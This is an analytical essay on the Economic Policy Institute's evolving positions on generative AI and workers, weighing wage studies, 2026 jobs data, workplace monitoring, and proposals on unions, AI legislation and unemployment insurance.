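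In the Economic Policy Institute post that accompanies the notes, Bivens says instead that the profit share has declined markedly "since 2022." Both statements can be true if the share was higher in 2022 than it is now but did not peak until the end of 2023. The difference matters because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and a peak at the end of 2023 would mean the fall began only after ChatGPT's first full year. The end of 2023 is the safer date to cite because the notes are more specific.

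On either date, the profit share is only loosely connected to AI. Owners still have 3 of the 5 percentage points they gained, and their share would probably have fallen anyway as supply problems eased. AI could have slowed the decline without a visible effect on the overall figure.

Azar and colleagues tested the effect on pay more directly, using US data on information, finance, real estate, professional services, company management and administrative support. The data came from a government survey of wages by occupation and industry from 2018 to 2025, and from Revelio Labs, which assembles employment histories from online résumés and professional profiles, with data up to June 2026. They compared highly exposed jobs with less exposed ones in the same industry or firm, before and after ChatGPT's release, and controlled for how easily people could do each job from home.

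The table gives the estimated change for a job at the 90th percentile of exposure relative to one at the 10th.

| Outcome | Relative change |
|---|---|
| Median hourly wage in 2025 (government survey) | −4.9% |
| Advertised wages by 2026 (Revelio) | −8.7% |
| Starting wages by 2026 (Revelio) | −10.8% |
| Workers leaving their employer each year | −3.0 points |
| Workers moving directly to another job each year | −2.8 points |
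| Employment (government survey) | No detectable change |

Starting pay fell by about 7.5 percent in junior positions and 3.2 percent in mid-level ones, with no clear effect in senior positions. It also fell for junior workers over 40, so the losses were not limited to new graduates. An earlier version of the study, cited in the Economic Security Project's *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition*, put the relative loss in average wages at 4.5 percent.

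The results on mobility bear on EPI's theory that employers can underpay workers who find it hard to leave. Azar and colleagues estimated the separation elasticity, which measures how strongly pay affects the rate at which people leave. Its average was −2.27, meaning that 1 percent higher pay reduces departures by about 2.27 percent. After ChatGPT's release it moved closer to zero in highly exposed jobs but hardly changed in the least exposed ones. A standard formula converts the elasticity, ignoring its minus sign, into a rough measure of employer power:

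(revenue a worker adds − wage) ÷ wage = 1 ÷ (2 × separation elasticity)

At an elasticity of 2.27, workers add 22 percent more revenue than they receive in pay. If the elasticity fell to 2, the gap would widen to 25 percent, and a worker who adds $25 an hour in revenue would earn $20.00 instead of about $20.50. Azar and colleagues regard this conversion as an illustration, since it leaves out bargaining and much else.

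The wage estimates compare exposed workers with other workers, so they don't show that AI has lowered average pay. The gap would look the same if exposed workers' pay had stayed flat while other workers' pay rose. In the government survey, the gap narrowed from 6.7 percent in 2024 to 4.9 percent in 2025, although one would expect the effect to grow as more firms adopted AI. The Revelio starting wages are partly estimates built from several sources. They fell more overall than at any level of seniority, so some of the decline may reflect a change in the kinds of positions firms were filling.

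A second US study uses records of what people do with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok 2026), from the investment firm Apollo, followed 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It found a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth in heavily exposed occupations after 2023 and no detectable effect on employment. The agreement with Azar and colleagues is encouraging, but the paper oddly finds no significant effect on top earners and a 24.3 percent decline for service workers, a drop that seems far too large to attribute to AI alone.

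In the May webinar, the Economic Policy Institute said there was "Not a lot of reason why AI will make this worse," referring to America's weak protections for workers' pay and conditions. The wage studies now provide a reason, because if AI leaves people with fewer good jobs to move to, it adds to the employer power that EPI considers the real problem. EPI's remedies could still be right, but technology would then help determine how employers and workers share the gains, which EPI says it mostly doesn't do.

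### Layoffs and the job market in late 2026

EPI also said in the webinar that there was probably "a bit of 'AI-washing'", meaning that firms blame AI for cuts they make for other reasons. A company that hired too many people or is losing customers might prefer to tell investors that it has become more efficient. The information sector is a plausible example, since EPI's figures imply that it grew by about 7 percent between 2019 and 2023 and then shrank to only 2 percent below its 2019 size. Much of that decline could be the end of a hiring boom. However, EPI mentions AI-washing in only a single line of its webinar notes and does not estimate how common it is.

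The US jobs report for November 2026 was weak, but it showed little sign that AI was the cause. Employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, transportation and warehousing 13,000, and government 12,000. Manufacturing gained 13,000, partly because of spending on AI. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation.

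Unemployment fell to 4.0 percent only because the labor force shrank, by about 178,000 in the month and 1 million over the year. One economist Rainey quotes thought the economy was at or near full employment, with few people left to hire. The meaning of the low rate depends heavily on whether people are leaving because of age, immigration policy or discouragement, and the headline figures can't separate these causes.

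The report's pay figures are more awkward for EPI. Hourly wages rose 3 percent over the year while prices rose about 3.7 percent, so real pay fell by roughly 0.7 percent. In 2000, when the unemployment rate was the same, pay rose broadly, which EPI credits to employers having to compete for staff. Prices can temporarily rise faster than wages in any labor market. But the low rates of hiring and quitting suggest another explanation, that 4 percent unemployment gives workers less bargaining power when few of them expect to find a better job.

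EPI's more recent publications on AI are mainly about policy. In October 2026, EPI's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* urged policymakers to acknowledge that AI was already affecting workers' rights and livelihoods, a more worried tone than in May. Better evidence may take time. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, concludes that federal data cannot yet show conclusively whether AI is changing the labor market. Government surveys often ask firms only whether they use AI, and nobody can link the answers to what happens to those firms' workers.

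## How could employers use AI against workers, and what would EPI do about it?

Employers can use AI to hold down pay without replacing anyone, because it makes it cheaper to monitor workers. EPI mostly recommends the same policies it would if AI didn't exist: stronger unions, better enforcement of labor law, and a safety net that lets people leave bad jobs. Since 2024 it has also backed some rules on AI itself, though it still considers them less important.

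### Paying well or watching closely

EPI takes its account of monitoring from a 1985 paper by the economist Samuel Bowles. Employers buy people's time, but they still have to get them to work hard, and their main threat is to fire anyone they catch slacking. They can strengthen the threat by paying more than workers could earn elsewhere, so that losing the job hurts, or by watching more closely. A simple version of the theory looks like this:

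lowest wage that secures effort = outside wage + (cost of effort ÷ chance of getting caught)

The Economic Policy Institute describes cheaper monitoring as a way to redistribute income to employers that may even shrink total income. Suppose a worker could earn $18 an hour elsewhere and regards the strain of working hard as a cost of $1 an hour. If supervisors catch one slacker in four, the employer has to pay $22 an hour to deter slacking. If new software catches one in two, $20 is enough. The worker's effort and output stay the same, but pay falls by $2. If the software costs $1 an hour per worker, the employer gains $1 and the worker loses $2, so together they are $1 worse off.

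EPI adds that heavier monitoring would lower measured productivity, because more working hours would go into supervision. This applies more to human supervisors than to software, which can monitor thousands of people with few extra staff. If the software also makes people work faster, measured productivity could rise while the job gets worse.

EPI thinks bargaining power matters more than the price of monitoring, because a union can insist on the high-wage approach. This is plausible, but in the model, cheaper monitoring lowers pay even when workers' bargaining power stays the same. EPI therefore goes too far when it says the problem is "almost never in the technology itself."

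EPI's best example is the "black box" in long-haul trucks. Trucking companies first installed these devices to check that drivers were taking the rest that safety rules require. Companies now like them partly because they make it possible to pay drivers only for the time they spend moving cargo. But the same records could help drivers. During the port backlogs of 2021 and 2022, many truckers waited for hours or even days without pay, and a black box could have proved that they were in the queue. EPI suspects that the Teamsters union would have kept the boxes out of trucks in the 1950s, when it was much stronger. Nobody can test that, but the example shows that who benefits from the data depends on more than the device itself.

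### Warehouses, call centers and hospitals

The Economic Policy Institute's *Federal AI legislation*, published on September 25, 2024, collects evidence from three industries. In warehouses, handheld scanners record how many packages workers handle and how long they take between scans, and companies use the data to set quotas and discipline workers. The National Employment Law Project (NELP), a worker advocacy group, found that 1 in 15 Amazon employees at sites with more than 1,000 workers suffers a recordable injury each year. NELP blames surveillance and constantly changing quotas, though EPI accepts that technology doesn't cause all of the injuries. The injury rate doesn't distinguish the effect of quotas from that of heavy lifting, and none of this involves generative AI.

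About two-thirds of call center workers in a 2023 survey said that automated monitoring, which is also a form of algorithmic management, made their jobs more stressful. Some call centers also use chatbots to suggest answers and other software to write up notes. These tools may well be generative AI, but the survey finding is about monitoring.

The evidence from nursing comes closest to generative AI. In a 2024 survey by National Nurses United, a union, nearly half of the nurses who received AI-generated reports on patients at the start of a shift said the reports differed from their own assessments. Other software in the survey scored how much care patients needed, which does not require generative AI. Either the nurse or the software could be right when they disagree, but the disagreement matters more if the nurse cannot correct the software. Between 30 and 40 percent of nurses whose employers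 used AI said they could not override certain assessments or predictions.

These cases are good evidence that employers can use software to make jobs more stressful and take decisions away from skilled staff. None of them measures pay, so they don't test the monitoring model's prediction that wages will fall.

### The three pillars

The first of the three "pillars" of EPI's September 2024 program is collective bargaining. EPI wants Congress to pass the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act, along with a companion bill for public employees. According to Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers need sectoral bargaining now more than ever*, the PRO Act would ban mandatory meetings at which employers give their views on unions, protect organizers from retaliation, introduce civil penalties for companies and their officers, and change the rules on who counts as an independent contractor.

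EPI also wants Congress to consider sectoral bargaining, which the PRO Act would not introduce. Unions and employers would negotiate minimum terms for a whole industry, perhaps through boards with members from business, labor and the public. This could be especially useful for AI. A warehouse company that agrees to slower quotas may lose business to a competitor that doesn't, but an industrywide agreement would bind both.

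The second pillar combines disclosure, enforcement and stronger employment standards. Many of the bills EPI reviewed would make employers tell workers how they use monitoring or automated decisions. EPI supports this but thinks it will achieve little by itself. A written explanation of a quota gives a warehouse worker no more leverage if the worker could still be fired for objecting to it. EPI therefore wants employers to file their disclosures in a public database, where unions and researchers could use them to find patterns across an industry. It also wants more money for the agencies that enforce labor law, standard audits of software, and a right for workers to sue.

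EPI prefers rules about outcomes to rules about particular tools, because employers can change their tools. When Congress wrote the Fair Labor Standards Act, which sets the federal minimum wage, it considered listing the arrangements employers might use to avoid the law, but chose a broad definition of employment instead.

EPI's 2024 reports give two other examples of how a narrow rule can fail:

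- In the mid-2010s, some employers programmed hiring software to reject applicants who had been out of work for six months. A ban on the practice would have helped some of those applicants, but mostly at the expense of other unemployed people, because there were too few jobs.
- The No Robot Bosses Act would stop employers from relying only on software to hire, fire or discipline people. But companies commonly say that software never makes such decisions alone, so many could claim that they already comply.

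The third pillar would make it easier for workers to leave their jobs. EPI wants very low unemployment, better unemployment insurance, and cheaper health care and more secure pensions that depend less on the employer. In the earlier example, the cost of changing jobs holds the cashier's pay at $22 an hour. If $1 of that cost comes from the risk of losing health insurance, public coverage would force the shop to pay $23. These policies would help workers without a union. EPI considers sound macroeconomic policy more important to pay and jobs than any amount of AI.

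### What the Writers Guild won

EPI's main example of bargaining over generative AI is the Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract with film and television producers. The contract lets writers use AI as a tool but forbids producers from using it to undermine writers' claims to credit. EPI concludes that unions and employers can settle such questions well when power is more balanced.

The contract shows that a union can win rules on generative AI without waiting for Congress, and that the rules don't have to ban the technology. But rules that protect credit don't necessarily protect the number of jobs. Writers are also in an unusually strong position, since many already belonged to a union and their strikes quickly make the news. SpaceDaily reported in June 2025 that dockworkers had won a moratorium on full automation of some port operations, and that actors had won a right to payment when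 studios use AI likenesses of them. It described such agreements as exceptional because most American unions have much less bargaining power.

### How far EPI has moved

In March 2024, EPI wrote that "very little AI-specific labor market policy" would do much to help workers. Even then, it welcomed AI clauses in union contracts and found many recent legislative proposals sensible, but it worried that they would distract people from unions, social insurance and unemployment.

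EPI was soon supporting more specific rules. The Economic Policy Institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* is a set of joint recommendations with NELP, the Center for American Progress and the Congressional Progressive Caucus Center. It was online by November 24, 2024, and probably came out after the September report, whose three pillars it repeats. The four groups asked Congress to:

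- ban firing and discipline by AI without human involvement, and give workers a chance to correct faulty data;
- ban facial and emotion recognition at work, the monitoring of union activity, and the prediction of workers' behavior;
- regulate automated staffing decisions that could endanger workers, clients or the public.

The ban on automated firing shares some of the weakness of the No Robot Bosses Act, because a manager could approve the software's decision without much thought. The right to a warning and to correct the data makes the ban stronger. In *Worker-centered policy recommendations in an era of AI*, the press release for the joint project, EPI's Celine McNicholas still warned that too much attention to AI would suit exploitative employers.

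By 2026 EPI was campaigning for AI legislation. On April 28 it and three partners, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, We Build Progress and Workshop, delivered a letter to Congress from 40 organizations. Two more signed by May 7, including the Future of Life Institute, better known for its work on catastrophic AI risks. The letter, in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), says Congress urgently needs to act and that federal law should be "a floor, not a ceiling." The signers were responding partly to a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump tried to block state AI laws. The letter endorses no particular bill, which presumably made it easier for so many groups to sign.

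EPI departed furthest from its earlier view in the May 7 webinar. In a discussion of how to check AI companies, it suggested a "token tax" to slow the use of AI. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models process, and companies often charge by the token. In its notes, EPI gives no rate or design for the tax. It also suggests requiring data center companies to leave local electricity or water systems better off.

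A token tax would be an odd tool for EPI's purposes. It would raise the cost of AI that helps a nurse as well as AI that replaces a bookkeeper, but barely affect truck black boxes or warehouse scanners, which use few or no tokens. EPI had written in March 2024 that even a complete ban on AI progress would do nothing to improve workers' position. The token tax appears in a single line, so it is safer to treat it as a suggestion than as a settled part of EPI's program.

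EPI and its three partners have since begun a series of policy briefs. The first, by Mary Beech, appeared on October 21, 2026. In it, EPI proposes to raise unemployment benefits and pay them for longer, widen and standardize eligibility, and give employers a reason to help former staff claim benefits rather than obstruct their claims. It also wants a system built around workers' needs, and better data to support people while they look for jobs. Beech is wary of a separate program for people who lose their jobs to AI, which would need its own eligibility rules and funding and might depend on Congress to renew it.

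The Economic Policy Institute published the second brief, *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* by Margaret Poydock and Samantha Sanders, on November 30. It argues that workers know best how AI affects their jobs, and that unions have already won limits on surveillance and protections against displacement. It asks policymakers to strengthen bargaining through bills like the PRO Act, which was also EPI's first recommendation in September 2024.

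EPI has therefore changed its mind less than the letter suggests. It now supports several laws aimed at AI and treats them as urgent, which it did not do in March 2024. But most of those laws concern algorithmic management, including firing and surveillance, and EPI already backed them in 2024. On jobs and pay, as of late 2026, it still favors unions, unemployment insurance and full employment.

### Benefits for everyone or for AI's victims?

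Others share EPI's preference for general unemployment insurance over a special program. The National Employment Law Project's *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026) points to the pandemic, when Congress added a patchwork of new programs instead of repairing the existing system. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* makes a similar case, arguing that nobody knows which workers AI will hurt.

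Officials running a program for workers displaced by AI would also have to decide why each person lost a job. Suppose an insurer lays off a claims clerk after buying AI software, moving some work abroad and losing customers. Officials would have to identify the main cause, and the insurer might have reasons to blame AI or to deny that AI was involved. Under ordinary unemployment insurance, officials have to determine whether the clerk was at fault, but not whether AI caused the layoff.

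Its weakness is that it usually covers only people who have lost a job. The best evidence of harm so far is that firms are hiring fewer young people into occupations exposed to AI, and a graduate whom nobody hires has no earlier wages to base a claim on. Wider eligibility could help, but only if it includes people with little or no work history.

Two days after EPI's October brief, Senate Democrats introduced a bill with similar aims. According to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026), the bill would set national minimum standards, cover more kinds of workers, and allow benefits to last 52 weeks, instead of the usual maximum of 26, when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent. This extension suits an ordinary recession better than the skills mismatch that worries Lisa Cook, because programmers who lost their jobs while overall unemployment was 4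 percent would not qualify for the full 52 weeks.

Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* also supports higher and longer benefits, but points out that the system was never meant to handle long disruptions or retrain people. Economist Robert Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* proposes a new form of insurance for workers whose jobs are disrupted by AI. EPI favors workforce development too, but so far it has focused much more on benefits than on how a displaced bookkeeper would find an equally good job.

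Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts the options into "brakes" that slow automation, "steers" that influence the choices of employers and workers, "buffers" such as the safety net, and "shifts" such as a shorter working week or wider sharing of AI's profits. EPI's suggestions cover most of these categories. The token tax is a brake, unemployment insurance is a buffer, and its call to redistribute ownership if labor loses most of its value would be a shift.

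### Steering the technology

Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson propose influencing the kind of AI that companies build. *Building pro-worker AI* (2026), their paper for the Hamilton Project at Brookings, defines pro-worker technology as technology that makes human skills and expertise more valuable. They accept that AI can displace many workers, but think it could also help people take on new tasks and acquire new expertise. Software that helps a bookkeeper do some of an accountant's work would meet their definition, unlike software that simply does the bookkeeping.

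EPI's 2024 reports offer little support for this approach. They treat the same device as good or bad for workers depending on who controls it, and they advise national policymakers not to micromanage how workplaces use AI. That view fits the truck black box well, but it does not fit AI that can do a whole job, because a union cannot keep the cashier's pay above the cost of such a machine for long. A tool that raised the cashier's value to the shop from $25 to $30 would leave much more to bargain over.

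In EPI's model, steering alone might not raise wages. If the cashier's other options stayed the same, the shop could keep paying $22 and take the whole gain. The two programs therefore work better together than as alternatives, since steering can raise what workers are worth to employers and bargaining can raise the share they receive. Steering is also difficult because a tool that helps an accountant may replace the accountant's assistant, and officials often won't know in advance which effect will be larger.

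### Can unions do the job?

EPI's program depends on a revival of unions that Congress has been unwilling to support. EPI wrote in 2024 that the PRO Act had "languished in Congress for far too long." Hertel-Fernandez (2026) notes in *Solidarity Insurance for AI* that union membership is at a historic low. Even a successful vote may not lead to a contract. Workers at an Amazon warehouse on Staten Island voted for a union in 2022 but still had no contract when EPI wrote its September 2024 report. Steffens, who testified to a House committee for EPI's partner We Build Progress, described the penalties for illegal union-busting as very slight, since a company may only have to post a notice admitting what it did.

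EPI would also pursue smaller steps, such as clarifying that workers have a right to bargain about AI, or setting up industry boards that deal only with AI. These steps also need legislation, though they require less from Congress. States could do some of this, and in the May webinar EPI named federal preemption as the biggest threat to state action. Hertel-Fernandez proposes having unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, which would put unions in contact with people who have never belonged to one. This would connect two of EPI's pillars, but it would need a Congress much friendlier to unions than recent ones.

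Unions don't all want the same thing from AI policy. Hsu and Martin (2026) report in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* that some are seeking more protection for workers, while the building trades are already benefiting from the data center boom. Electricians and construction workers might lose their jobs if a token tax slowed demand for AI.

A more basic difficulty is that workers' bargaining power depends on how much employers need them. Writers and dockworkers could win limits on automation because studios and ports couldn't run without them. If generative AI could produce scripts that audiences liked just as much, a writers' strike would threaten studios far less. When EPI was asked in May what to do if rapid adoption of AI coincided with a poor labor market for many workers, it again recommended policies to correct the imbalance of power. That is reasonable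 while employers still need most of their staff, but EPI's answer leaves out how unions would keep their leverage as that need declined.

This is a reason to bargain over generative AI early, before employers can easily do without the workers they are bargaining with. Early bargaining fits EPI's recent campaign better than it fits EPI's 2024 advice not to be distracted by the latest technology. But contracts expire, and a union that wins good terms now may have to defend them a few years later, when AI could be much more capable.
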